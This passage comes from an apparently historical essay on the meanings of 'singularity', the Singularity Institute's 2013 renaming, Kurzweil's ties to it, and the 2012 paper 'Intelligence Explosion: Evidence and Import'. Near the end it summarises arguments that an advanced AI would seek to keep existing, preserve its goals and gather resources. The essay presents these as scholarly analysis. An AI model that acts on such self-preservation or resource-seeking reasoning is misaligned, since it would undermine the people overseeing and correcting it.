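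But some of Good's conclusions don't hold in the wider version, which includes enhanced people. If people enhance their own intelligence, then human intelligence rises, and only unenhanced people are left behind. Good's remark about a last invention doesn't fit either, because people who improve their own brains would go on inventing.

The speed may not carry over either. If each round of improvement makes the designers 10 per cent better, ten rounds make them about 2.6 times as good. That takes less than a year if each round is a month spent redesigning a program, but 250 years if each round is the 25 years needed to raise a new generation of genetically altered children. The feedback is equally strong in both cases, but only the program could meet the essay's strong claim, which requires progress at the speed of transistors.

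In a message from the 1998 discussion, Yudkowsky admitted that if the Singularity came through "neurological enhancement", his detailed description of a seed AI and the conclusions he drew from it would be "totally irrelevant". His 2007 essay therefore gives one name to both routes, though he had treated them as needing separate analysis. The Institute's 2011 draft was closer to Good. Its account of an intelligence explosion is about a machine that becomes better than people at designing AI, and does not mention enhanced humans.

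### Who coined the word

At the end of the essay, Yudkowsky says the original meaning of "Singularity" is the event-horizon thesis of Vinge, "who coined the word". Vinge never claimed to have coined it. His 1993 paper cites a use from the 1950s, and in 1998 he wrote that the first reference he knew of "was by von Neumann".

In *John von Neumann*, an obituary in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about how technology and ways of living were changing faster and faster, as if heading for "some essential singularity" after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. The obituary appeared twenty-five years before Vinge first used the word in print.

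It isn't certain whether von Neumann or Ulam chose the word "singularity". Ulam quotes von Neumann directly in the preceding sentence, but in the one containing the word he only summarises their conversation. The rest of the obituary gives some support to each possibility. Ulam says that von Neumann liked to make ironical remarks on history "with a mathematician's formulation", and "essential singularity" would be a good example. In mathematics, the term means a point near which a function behaves too wildly to have any limit. But Ulam used mathematical terms in this way too. On the next page he describes von Neumann's method of forecasting political events as "a sort of analytic continuation", which means extending a function beyond the region where it is already known, something singularities can block.

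Ulam's wording may also be loose. He told J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Princeton institute where von Neumann had worked, that he had written the first draft "in haste" to meet a deadline and had not yet corrected it (Ulam 1957). However, the journal lists the article as received on 8 February 1958, so he had some weeks to make changes.

The best defence of Yudkowsky is that he meant one sense of the word, not the word itself. Vinge distinguished his sense from von Neumann's, and on the surviving evidence he may well have been the first to tie the word to superhuman minds. But this defence weakens the claim about the original meaning. The conversation Ulam reports starts from accelerating technology and ends with a point beyond which life as we know it can't continue, so it combines parts of two schools and doesn't mention superhuman minds. If the earliest use determines the original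 meaning, none of the three schools has it.

### Other ways of dividing the subject

Other writers divided the meanings differently. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, had listed three by 1998: a leap to something more than human, an inflection point where progress starts to slow, and a wall beyond which we can't predict. *An Overview of Models of Technological Singularity*, which he wrote for a 2010 workshop in Lugano, lists nine. He regarded accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion as the main groups. The other six are self-improving technology, the emergence of superintelligence, a phase transition to new forms of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, the inflection point, and infinite progress. The Institute's draft cites this paper for the variety of meanings.

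Yudkowsky could reply that most of the extra entries are definitions without arguments, which his essay deliberately left out. That reply works for infinite progress, which hardly anybody defends, but not for the complexity crisis. In a complexity crisis, a more interconnected world brings larger rewards but becomes less stable, until it reaches a breaking point and has to work differently afterwards. This argument has premises and a conclusion, so it meets Yudkowsky's own standard, but it doesn't belong to any of his three schools.

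In his 2010 paper, Chalmers distinguished weaker and stronger senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, it means ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, which combines two of the schools that Yudkowsky wanted to keep separate. In the strict sense, it means a point where speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers took as central a sense between these two, an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

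*Singularity Hypotheses* instead divides the scenarios by who becomes superintelligent, with parts titled "A Singularity of Artificial Superintelligence" and "A Singularity of Posthuman Superintelligence". In the artificial scenario, for which it cites Vinge, accelerating progress in computing leads to an intelligence explosion, so the schools appear as stages of one process. In the posthuman scenario, for which it cites Kurzweil, people enhance themselves and overcome ageing and disease. This division separates machines from enhanced people, which Yudkowsky's core claim combines, but it is less helpful for identifying what evidence each forecast needs.

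| Author | Basis of the division | Categories | Place of Good's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Premises and conclusions | Accelerating change, event horizon, intelligence explosion | A school of its own, widened to include enhanced people |
| Sandberg | Meanings in use | Nine, including Yudkowsky's three | One entry, separate from self-improving technology and from the emergence of superintelligence |
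| Chalmers | How much the speaker is committed to | Loose, moderate and strict senses | The moderate sense, for which he keeps the word "singularity" |
| Eden and colleagues | Who becomes superintelligent | Artificial minds, posthumans | The artificial scenario, with a biological counterpart in the other |

Yudkowsky's division is still the most useful for anyone worried that the forecasts lack evidence, because it shows which objections bear on which claims. But that doesn't mean the Institute had to give up the word "singularity". Chalmers chose one meaning for it at the start of his paper, built a careful argument on Good's, and called the conclusion a singularity throughout. Vinge was less attached to the term. In 1998 he agreed with a commenter that its greatest weakness was suggesting that something becomes infinite, and said he liked the alternative "the transcendence", though he noted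 that it could sound religious.

Keeping the word "singularity" is harder when many authors use it. In their overview, Eden and colleagues define the technological singularity as an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation, and perhaps human nature, before the middle of the century. Their definition does not include intelligence, and Good's argument has no such date. A reader who comes from Chalmers to Modis's chapter, "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen", would expect a reply to Good but find a reply to Kurzweil. In the same volume, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing for the Institute, introduce "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" in their opening lines as two names for the same chain of events.

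## Why the Institute turned against the word "singularity"

By mid-2012, people at the Institute were considering dropping "Singularity" from its name. On 19 June, somebody writing on its behalf asked LessWrong's readers for replacements in the post *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"* (2012). The author said the idea had come from someone else and admitted to being fond of the old name. The author also thought the Institute "almost certainly" wouldn't change its name within a year, but it did so seven months later.

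The post begins with the story of a potential supporter who found the Institute's website, wondered whether its mission was worth caring about, and sent its short summary to an AI researcher for an opinion. The researcher replied with a critique of Kurzweil's technology curves. But the summary did not mention accelerating change, and the Institute's researchers tended to be agnostic about Moore's law. The author concluded that the AI researcher had seen the word "Singularity" and apparently not read the summary. The author also had a friend in Britain who never used the word when discussing the risks of AI, because the people he knew thought the accelerating-change version was "a bit mental".

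The AI researcher misunderstood the Institute's argument, while the British friend understood it but wanted to avoid embarrassment. In both cases the reputation of Kurzweil's claims hurt the Institute, so a different name might have helped. A new name would help less with people who knew what an intelligence explosion was and found that idea silly too.

According to the post, "singularity" used to mean an intelligence explosion, the arrival of machine superintelligence or an event horizon, until the success of Kurzweil's 2005 book led most people to take it as accelerating change. The older usage was less settled than this suggests, since Yudkowsky had complained about the accelerating-change meaning in 2000. The author conceded that technical writers still often used the word for an intelligence explosion, but argued that this was not a strong enough reason to keep it in the Institute's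 name if it was driving away "many of the people we care most about reaching".

Those people were no longer mainly the rich converts and technology enthusiasts of Yudkowsky's 2000 plan. The 2012 post is more concerned with AI researchers and the people who ask them for advice, and a word that attracted the earlier audience could easily put this one off.

The author suggested four names: the Center for AI Safety, the I.J. Good Institute, Beneficial Architectures Research and A.I. Impacts Research. None includes the phrase "intelligence explosion", although the author used it in the post to explain what the Institute worked on. One reader thought Good's name sounded the most prestigious. Others replied that hardly anyone had heard of him, that people would assume he had founded the institute, and that "The Good Institute" sounded like a charity or a religious group. "Beneficial Architectures"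 made several readers think of buildings. The Center for AI Safety was popular, though one reader asked who would want to join people worried about the safety of something that didn't exist yet.

The Institute had asked the public for a name before. In *Help! Name suggestions needed for Rationality-Inst!*, it requested suggestions for a training organisation it planned to spin off, and a reader came up with the winner, the Center for Applied Rationality.

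### How common the confusion was

Supporters had complained about the word before the post appeared. In a forum thread, one commenter said that academics often couldn't distinguish the Institute from activities connected with Kurzweil, such as Singularity University, and assumed it was behind them. The commenter said the academics were suspicious of the university, which charged $25,000 for two months, and thought Kurzweil's ideas about exponential change were naive. Another commenter was often embarrassed to mention the Institute's full name, because many people took "singularity" as a red flag for "crazy". A third expected the word to become a "connotational dumping ground" for every futuristic prediction anyone could think of.

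The commenter who described the academics wanted more than a new word. He or she thought the Institute should present its research on preferences and decision theory as an attempt to solve a hard problem, separate from singularity ideas in general. In the commenter's view, those ideas, "even in the intelligence explosion variety", were not essential to the research. Anyone who agreed would have had more reason to choose a name that mentioned neither idea than to replace "singularity" with Good's phrase.

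More reports of confusion came after the Institute changed its name in January 2013. One commenter said that almost everyone who wasn't deeply familiar with the Institute or Singularity University had mixed them up, including nearly every journalist. Another had tried to explain LessWrong to people in a pub, and those who recognised the word "singularity" said "ah, Kurzweil!" *The Singularity Wars*, a LessWrong post from early 2013 on the history of these organisations, says that graduates of the university would say "I was at Singularity last week", as someone might say "I was at Harvard".

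The Institute had made this mix-up easier by shortening its name to the Singularity Institute, dropping "for Artificial Intelligence". One supporter, who stressed that they did not speak for the Institute, explained that the founders had picked the full name before anyone understood the dangers of AI, so "for" no longer fitted. The short form solved that problem, but it left "Singularity" as the only distinctive word in the name and made the Institute sound like a sister organisation of Singularity University.

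Yudkowsky tells readers of his website's overview page to forget the word "singularity", which he says has acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations". He adds that the kind of Singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law. The page has no date and contains text of different ages. It uses the name the Institute took in 2013, but also includes the statement that a book is "now supposed to come out in late 2006". He may therefore have turned against the word before his 2007 essay on the three schools, or long after it.

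This evidence is all anecdotal, and much of it comes from people who already supported the Institute. Nobody seems to have counted how many people made the mistake. Still, the stories come from academics, journalists and drinkers in a pub, and they describe the same misunderstanding of the name. They are good evidence that the confusion was common, but much weaker evidence of how many supporters or researchers the Institute lost because of it.

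### Kurzweil's place in the Institute

People had good reasons to connect the Institute with Kurzweil. He joined its advisory board in 2004, as did Bostrom, and later became a director, at least on paper. The Singularity Institute's *Master Document* (2008), an early planning draft dated 9 January, lists five directors: Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins, Tyler Emerson, Ray Kurzweil and Michael Raimondi. It lists eight advisers separately, and Kurzweil is not among them. Yudkowsky appears only as a research fellow. Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of accelerating change, therefore held a higher formal position in the Institute at that time than Yudkowsky, who described the three schools.

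It is less clear how long Kurzweil stayed or how much he did. *The Singularity Wars* says he served on the board "in varying capacities" until 2010, but its author took the dates from Wikipedia and only vaguely remembered seeing him listed as a board member in 2007. Someone who had not been around in those years but had looked at the minutes replied that Emerson and Kurzweil had misunderstood each other, and that Kurzweil hadn't known he was on the board for most of the time he was "on" it. If so, he can have had little influence as a director, but outsiders who saw him listed as one had no way of knowing that.

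The Institute also publicised Kurzweil's work. In *February 2008 Update*, a newsletter to supporters, Emerson (2008) put Kurzweil first under "Leadership news". Emerson reported that Kurzweil had helped choose a list of great engineering challenges for the National Academies, and had discussed them at the unveiling in relation to *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil had also given a keynote to game developers about the accelerating price performance of information technologies. Yudkowsky shared the sixth and last item with Ben Goertzel, the Institute's director of research.

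That item announced a paper by Goertzel on Kurzweil's book and a critique of it by Drew McDermott. In the abstract, Goertzel says that Kurzweil does an excellent job of working out one plausible scenario, in which human-level AI first comes from emulating a human brain. He then offers an alternative, in which it first comes from AIs unlike humans that operate in virtual worlds. He also defends the idea of a Singularity through "iteratively self-improving AI, as described by Kurzweil" against McDermott's objections. Goertzel was crediting Kurzweil with what is essentially Good's mechanism, and the Institute sent this out in its newsletter five months after Yudkowsky had complained about people mixing the schools together. A supporter who read it could easily have thought that the Institute's job was to refine Kurzweil's ideas.

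The Singularity Summit was the most visible link between the Institute and Kurzweil. A press release, *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration*, names the Summit's founders as Emerson, Kurzweil and Thiel, and quotes Kurzweil calling it "the premier conference on the Singularity". MIRI's page about the conference, *Singularity Summit*, lists the founders as MIRI itself, Kurzweil and Thiel. According to an update in Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, Emerson wrote before the first Summit, in May 2006, to say that it was a Stanford event, organised by the university's Symbolic Systems Program, and not an Institute event. Whatever the formal arrangement was that year, both later accounts tie the Summit to the Institute as well as to Kurzweil.

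The Summit's programme did little to separate the schools. MIRI lists robotics, brain-computer interfaces and regenerative medicine among the topics, as well as AI. *The Singularity Wars* describes the Summit as "always off-topic" for the Institute and closer to the interests of Singularity University, because the speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them. According to Timelines Wiki, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both spoke at the October 2012 Summit. Four months earlier, the Institute had asked for a name that would stop people from confusing it with Kurzweil.

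The post on alternative names attributes the problem to the success of Kurzweil's book and doesn't mention any of this. The omission matters because the Institute could not change what people had learned from a bestseller, but it could stop running a conference with the book's author, which it did when it sold the Summit that December.

### Arguments for keeping the name

Most readers who replied to *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"* were happy to suggest names, but some thought the change was a mistake. One asked whether there was any "rigorous evidence" for it, arguing that a new name was expensive and risky and that the case rested on "mere anecdote". This reader proposed trying something cheaper first, such as a line on the website saying "Pioneering safe-AI research" and a summary that discussed the dangers of smarter-than-human AI before introducing the intelligence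 explosion.

The same reader had a better explanation for the AI researcher's mistake. The Institute wrote in the first paragraph of its summary that AI beyond some threshold "would snowball, creating a cascade of self-improvements". This sounds a lot like accelerating change, which also involves growth that feeds on itself, and someone skimming may not notice what is growing. If the researcher had read that far, the word "Singularity" was only part of the problem, and "intelligence explosion" might have led to the same reply.

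Someone else suggested writing back to such critics, agreeing that Kurzweil's argument was poor and recommending something better to read. But the Institute could do this only if it heard about the criticism. It had learned of the AI researcher because the potential supporter passed the story on. Other people who asked a sceptical friend for advice may have lost interest without telling the Institute, so the size of the problem is unknown and could have been large even if few cases were known.

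Explaining the different meanings could also backfire. One commenter pointed out that people who already associated the singularity with technology curves might hear the explanation as "internal doctrinal squabbling" among the "loony people" who obsess over those curves. This is a weakness in Yudkowsky's 2007 approach. His essay helps readers willing to spend ten minutes on the distinctions, but the AI researcher in the story apparently wasn't willing to read a summary.

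Other readers thought the word was still useful for recruitment. They argued that people interested in Kurzweil's singularity would come across the Institute, and that some of them were clever and comfortable with strange ideas about the far future. One reader asked if "Louie" hadn't found the Institute that way, presumably meaning Louie Helm, who worked with Muehlhauser. (A later reply to *The Singularity Wars* says that Helm came through the writings about AI, so he may not be a good example.) Another reader admitted to having confused Yudkowsky with Kurzweil and thought better of the Institute because he believed Yudkowsky had created character-recognition software.

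One proposal was to keep the Singularity Institute to run the Summit and move most of the staff to a new organisation for AI risk. Somebody objected that the Summit brought in a lot of the Institute's revenue. In an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), the Institute had described the Summit as "(slightly) revenue-positive". Both statements could be true if ticket sales and sponsorship were large but the conference cost nearly as much to run, in which case the Institute would lose little money directly by giving it up. Donors were a more serious consideration, because the Institute was "almost solely supported by individuals", according to the 2008 planning draft, and some of them may have first heard of it at a Summit.

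The harshest critic accused the Institute of planning to disguise itself. The critic thought that it did crackpot research, that its name helped people see this easily, and that without this warning they would waste time or money on it. In the critic's view, an organisation could honestly rename itself by first changing its goals and plans and then choosing a name that described them, but not by studying public reactions to find the words that would bring in the most donations. The critic thought "Center for AI Safety" failed this test because the Institute did no work on the safety of self-driving cars or any other ordinary AI. Its work assumed an extreme intelligence explosion, a kind of singularity, so the critic considered the old name accurate.

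Several readers wanted a moderator to step in, but one said that the comments made sense "despite the source and tone". This reader thought that an organisation does look suspicious when it adopts a milder name, and that most people would take "AI" to mean the ordinary kind. Another reader saw no attempt to mislead, because the public now associated "singularity" with Kurzweil, and the Institute's mission was different and rather more mundane.

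The critic's test is a good one, but its result depends on which change the Institute was considering. A broad name such as "Center for AI Safety" could hide how unusual the Institute's assumptions were. Replacing "singularity" with "intelligence explosion" hides nothing, since Good's phrase is just as dramatic and describes more exactly what the Institute expected. The test also assumes that the public understood the old name. If most people thought it referred to Kurzweil's curves, it misled them about the Institute, whatever the founders had meant by it.

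Commenters also questioned how much a new name could achieve. One knew a "prestigious academic type" who had dismissed the Institute because of its name alone. Another replied that the academic might well have dismissed it anyway after reading further, since many of its premises seemed more far-fetched than the singularity. A third thought the Institute should worry less about its name and more about its people. It warned that general AI would be dangerous without proof of its friendliness, while two of its listed advisers, Goertzel and Steve Omohundro, were each trying to build a general AI.

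A commenter in another discussion said that the real threat to the Institute's credibility was the perception that it was an isolated subculture that didn't talk to other AI researchers. The commenter recommended a peer-reviewed journal on Friendly AI, and thought that finding "the right euphemism" for the name was not the most important task. Adopting I. J. Good's phrase could not replace a journal. At most, it could ensure that a sceptical researcher rejected the Institute's own argument instead of Kurzweil's, so that the Institute could at least respond to the objections.

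### New titles for old texts

The Institute also replaced "singularity" in the titles of existing texts. Muehlhauser's introduction to the subject, called the "Singularity FAQ" in 2011, later became the "Intelligence Explosion FAQ". According to Timelines Wiki, singularity.org led to the FAQ from 18 July to 20 October 2011. His series "Facing the Singularity" became the book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, and "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", a chapter he wrote with Helm for *Singularity Hypotheses*, became "Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics".

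| Text | Old title | New title | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAQ | Singularity FAQ | Intelligence Explosion FAQ | Old title in use in July 2011 and after Muehlhauser became executive director that November |
| Popular book | Facing the Singularity | Facing the Intelligence Explosion | Published under the new title on 1 February 2013 |
| Chapter | The Singularity and Machine Ethics | Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics | New title in the 2012 collection |

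The Computer History Museum profile helps to date the changes. It calls Muehlhauser executive director of the Singularity Institute, so it was written between November 2011 and January 2013, and it still uses the old titles of the FAQ and the popular series. The book appeared under its new title two days after the Institute took its new name. The chapter came earlier, in the same collection as the survey paper by Muehlhauser and Salamon, which has its own disclaimers about what the Institute was not arguing. The Institute seems to have changed its vocabulary first in work for academics and later in its introductions for the public, although the date of the FAQ's new title is uncertain.

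The Institute probably moved its main site from singinst.org to singularity.org between February and May 2012, adopting a more prominent "singularity" address at about the time it began to consider giving up the word. A reader who replied to the post on alternative names linked to the list of advisers at singularity.org, and the Institute announced its new name on that site in January 2013. *The Singularity Wars* describes singularity.org as a "cool new domain name" that arrived shortly before it stopped being relevant. Timelines Wiki reports the move in the opposite direction and explains it as part of a shift away from advocacy for the singularity.

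The planning draft of January 2008 may show earlier doubts about the word. The draft has "X Summit" and "X Challenge" where one would expect "Singularity Summit" and "Singularity Challenge", and it also uses an X in the names of a planned dinner, blog and membership scheme. The staff may have been considering another brand four years before the public discussion, or the X may have been shorthand in a very rough document.

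The new label made the argument easier to defend, even if every premise stayed the same. A reader who opens a "Singularity FAQ" may reasonably expect it to defend Kurzweil's dates or explain why the future is unknowable, whereas an "Intelligence Explosion FAQ" has to defend only Good's claim.

But the Institute's circle had also changed part of its argument over the years, as two introductions for newcomers show. The passage that Nova copied from the Institute's website in 2004 and Yudkowsky's overview both give a version of Good's argument. The 2004 passage uses the word "Singularity", whereas Yudkowsky uses "intelligence explosion" and credits Good.

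The larger difference is about prediction. Yudkowsky's overview leaves out the black-hole comparison of 2004 and gives a reason to think we can predict something important about smarter-than-human minds. Suppose you offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would refuse, because he knows he would then kill people, and he doesn't want that now. In the same way, a mind that can modify itself precisely will judge each change by its current goals, so it will tend to reject changes to those goals. Yudkowsky infers that the future may depend on the goals of the first mind smart enough to improve itself.

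The argument works only if the mind can foresee what each modification will do, and Yudkowsky presents only a rough version of it. He describes his research programme as an attempt to work out a formal theory, including the difficult case in which a mind modifies the part of itself that makes the modifications. Even the rough version conflicts with the strong event-horizon claim, because it implies that people can forecast what a far more intelligent mind will want even if they cannot forecast what it will do. It also gives people a reason to work on the goals of such a mind before anyone builds it, which would be pointless if nothing about its behaviour could be known in advance.

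## The 2012 paper "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"

In the first chapter after the editors' overview of *Singularity Hypotheses*, Muehlhauser and Salamon try to make the case for an intelligence explosion without using Kurzweil's premises. They explain on the second page that people associate "singularity" with "several claims and approaches we will not defend", so they first list what they are not claiming.

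"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" defends three claims. The first is that there is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100. The second is that, if they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. The third is that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value, whereas a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

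### What the authors decline to assume

The chapter is meant not to rely on the argument that Eden and colleagues call the Argument from Acceleration in their overview. That argument predicts that human life will be radically transformed, on the premise that technology will keep accelerating for at least several more decades.

Muehlhauser and Salamon do not assume that Moore's law will continue, that technological trends are exponential rather than S-shaped, or that AI progress will speed up. Nor do they assume that hardware trends determine progress in software, or that a faster computer necessarily thinks faster. They cite the chapters by Modis and by Plebe and Perconti here, so they are deliberately allowing that the critics of acceleration may be right.

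"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" also avoids detailed stories about the future, because a story with many steps can be improbable even when each step is probable. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90 per cent chance, the whole story has only a 35 per cent chance. The paper focuses instead on outcomes that can come about in many ways, such as the evolution of eyes or the emergence of markets. If an outcome has ten independent routes, each with only a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 65 per cent. The routes to AI are not independent, though, since a war or a long stall in hardware would hold up most of them at once.

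"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" also does not assume that an intelligent machine would be conscious or would run on a conventional computer. A chess program pursues a goal without being conscious, so proving that machines cannot be conscious would not prove that they cannot reshape the world.

The editors used acceleration and discontinuity together as the test of whether a paper was about the singularity, and they still put this chapter first. "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" does not rely on accelerating technology before human-level AI arrives, but an intelligence explosion is itself a period of accelerating improvement. Thorstad, a philosopher who has since criticised the idea, puts this later acceleration at the centre of the hypothesis he examines.

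### What they mean by "intelligence" and "AI"

"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" takes its first definition of intelligence from a survey by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who found that most definitions come close to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The paper calls this ability optimization power. Following Yudkowsky, it then divides optimization power by the resources the agent uses, so that if two agents achieve the same results, the one that needs less computing is more intelligent. It thus defines intelligence as a capacity for "efficient cross-domain optimization of the world according to the agent's preferences". A chess program has little of it because it works in only one domain. The definition does not specify what the agent prefers, and the third claim depends on this.

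Dividing optimization power by resources is a problem because a machine can achieve more while its measured intelligence falls. Suppose a program solves 100 problems a day on ten computers and 150 on twenty. Its optimization power has risen by half, but its intelligence has fallen from 10 problems per computer to 7.5. Muehlhauser asked LessWrong's readers for comments in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*, and one pointed out that extra hardware would not make a machine more intelligent under the paper's definition. "If you are going to introduce definitions stick by them," the reader wrote. Another worried that bacteria might count as smarter than people, since they achieve far less but also use far fewer resources.

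The printed chapter concedes the point about hardware in a footnote. This does little to weaken its argument, because it describes the explosion as leading to systems whose *capabilities* far surpass those of humanity. But the concession does mean that an "intelligence explosion" could happen partly, or even mostly, without a rise in intelligence as the chapter defines it.

"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" defines "AI" as a system that matches or exceeds human intelligence in virtually all domains of interest. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, does not qualify because it could not do original science or cope with being dropped in a pond. The paper distinguishes whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a brain detailed enough to reproduce its thinking, from "de novo AI", for which people would have to invent the software. Either kind would be at least as good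 as people at designing AI, since that is one of the domains of interest.

### Human-level AI before 2100

Muehlhauser and Salamon begin by explaining why gut feelings about when AI will arrive shouldn't be trusted. People are overconfident in their predictions, and experts on AI seem no better. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser and Salamon consider several forecasting methods, including asking experts, extrapolating hardware trends and measuring research effort, and find none that has proved reliable over long periods.

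One method uses only the time that has passed since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where serious work on AI began. A footnote in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" describes a weighted coin tossed every year to decide whether AI arrives. If the yearly chance of AI is *p*, the chance of 56 years without it is (1 − *p*)⁵⁶. The footnote gives the result for yearly chances of 90 and 10 per cent. The table extends the calculation to smaller chances and adds the chance that each coin gives AI between 2013 and the end of 2099.

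| Chance of AI each year | Chance of 56 years without AI | Chance of AI before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10⁻⁵⁶ | Practically certain |
| 10% | 0.3% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 57% | 58% |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 0.009% |

Fifty-six years of failure is therefore strong evidence against a 10 per cent chance of AI arriving each year, but it hardly separates the last two rows. Somebody who at first thought a 1 per cent coin and a one-in-a-million coin equally likely would now favour the latter by only about 64 to 36. Yet the two coins imply very different chances of AI arriving this century. "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" acknowledges that the model leaves such possibilities "more or less untouched" and offers it only as a starting point.

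To get a single forecast, we have to say how likely each weighting was before the first toss. "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" refers to Laplace's rule of succession, which treats all weightings as equally likely at the start and gives a 60 per cent chance of AI before 2100. But if the count begins in 2008, with the first conference on artificial general intelligence, there have been only four failures, and the rule gives 95 per cent. The paper warns that the starting date matters. The assumption about weightings matters at least as much, because the rule initially treats a yearly chance above 50 per cent as being as likely as one below it.

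"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" next lists things that could slow progress or speed it up. Progress might slow because Moore's law ends, the easy discoveries run out, society collapses, or people decide that they don't want to create their successors. It might speed up through better algorithms, larger datasets, advances in neuroscience, more scientists, and competition among firms and states to be first. The paper's example of better algorithms is chess. In 1997 Deep Blue played at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using about 1.5 trillion instructions a second. In 2003 a program called Deep Junior played at that level with a hundredth as many. Hardware that doubled in speed every two years would have improved eightfold over the same period. The software improved much more than that, but this is a single, narrow case.

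A newcomer to the subject who read the draft could not see how the conclusion followed from these lists, and suggested naming the hard problems researchers had already solved. The printed chapter names two theoretical designs, AIXI and the Gödel machine. AIXI is Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the best expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but an approximation learned to play noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simplified form of poker. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own program once it has proved the change useful.

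These designs are good evidence that people can describe general intelligence and self-improvement precisely, but weak evidence about when AI will arrive. Neither shows how much computing a useful version would need, and "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" admits that building AI is probably not just a matter of finding better approximations to AIXI. The paper concludes that nobody should be 90 per cent confident that AI will arrive this century, or 90 per cent confident that it won't. It calls this claim reasonable but "not scientific". The claim leaves a very wide range of probabilities open, but it holds up well as a rejection of confidence in either direction.

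### How hardware trends return

"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" lists more hardware first among its accelerators. It notes that computing power has grown exponentially for at least four decades, and expects it to be far greater in a few decades even if growth slows. This is consistent with the paper's disclaimers, because the argument relies on continued growth and not on any particular curve. A complete stall would still weaken the argument, because cheap computing lets researchers run more experiments, handle more data and use cruder methods.

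Muehlhauser and Salamon rely most on hardware trends when they discuss whole brain emulation. They think extrapolating these trends may be useful for forecasting emulation because evolution has already produced the software. In the scenario they consider perhaps most likely, emulation requires better microscopes and automated scanning, along with "relatively business-as-usual development" of brain models and computers. One of their final reasons for expecting AI this century is that emulation seems possible and, partly because of the hardware trend, more predictable than other routes.

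The rate at which computing gets cheaper also affects how sudden the change would be. "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" points out that if software is the bottleneck, cheap computers will pile up while researchers look for the right program, and the first AI could then run as thousands of copies. Suppose the software comes twenty years after the hardware is good enough. If the price of computing halves every two years, each copy will cost about a thousandth of what it would have cost at the start. If the price halves every five years, each will cost a sixteenth. So the paper's expectation of thousands of cheap copies on the first day depends on something like Moore's law, though its claim that an explosion would happen does not.

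"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" also makes a weaker, minor argument from a trend in data storage. It predicts that datasets will grow greatly, and adds that several technologies promise to outpace "Kryder's law", by which the density of magnetic disks doubles about every 18 months. A reader of the draft asked who would create the useful data to fill the disks.

### From human-level to superhuman AI

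The claim about an intelligence explosion is that machines could become far more capable than people and that they would try to do so. To support the first point, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" lists seven advantages of digital minds.

| Advantage | The human limit | What a machine might do |
|---|---|---|
| Computing resources | 85–100 billion neurons in a skull | Use a "brain" the size of a warehouse |
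| Communication speed | Nerve signals travel at 75 metres a second or less | Move to faster hardware |
| Serial depth | About 100 steps in a row for any rapid computation | Run much longer sequences of steps |
| Copying | Education improves one person | Replace every other AI with copies of the best one |
| Editing | Nobody can do precise, repeatable surgery on neurons | Change its own settings and test the results |
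| Coordination | People have different goals | Work as a group of copies with the same goals |
| Rationality | Inconsistent goals and weak follow-through | Plan consistently and carry out tedious plans |

Some of the advantages are better supported than others. "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" cites a correlation of about 0.35 between brain size and IQ to suggest that a bigger brain helps, but that accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in IQ. The advantage of copying is better supported, since anyone who can run a program can copy it. If one AI becomes 10 per cent better at earning money than the others, its owner can replace all the others with copies of it.

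Even so, copies may be less useful than one would expect from their number. A reader of the draft argued that identical minds would neglect the same lines of research, so that "a billion einsteins might ignore quantum physics". The reader also expected copies working on the same subject to duplicate each other's effort. Editing the copies to make them different could reduce both problems, but less similar copies would coordinate less easily.

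"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" cites arguments by Omohundro and Bostrom to show that machines would use these advantages. The arguments concern convergent instrumental goals, which help with almost any other goal. For example, an AI that wants to prove theorems will prove more of them if it continues to exist, keeps wanting to prove theorems, becomes more intelligent and acquires more resources. So we can expect almost any advanced AI to try to improve itself, whatever its makers asked it to do. Good had worried in 1962 that a selfish machine might refuse to design its replacement, but on this argument it would agree as long as the replacement shared its goals.

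That condition may be hard to meet. The paper later describes keeping an AI's goals stable during radical self-modification as an unsolved problem for its human designers. If an early AI can't solve it either, its wish to keep its goals gives it a reason to improve itself slowly or not at all. One reader thought the draft's section on these drives built "a lot of speculation on little evidence".

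"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" then restates Good's feedback loop and adds a point about bottlenecks, which it credits to Hanson. Suppose that machines do some share of the design work almost instantly and people do the rest at the old speed. When the machines' share rises from 50 to 51 per cent, the whole job goes only 2 per cent faster. When it rises from 98 to 99 per cent, the remaining human work halves and the job goes twice as fast. At 100 per cent, the human bottleneck disappears. Progress could therefore look unimpressive for a long time and then become very fast, even if every step in automation is the same size.

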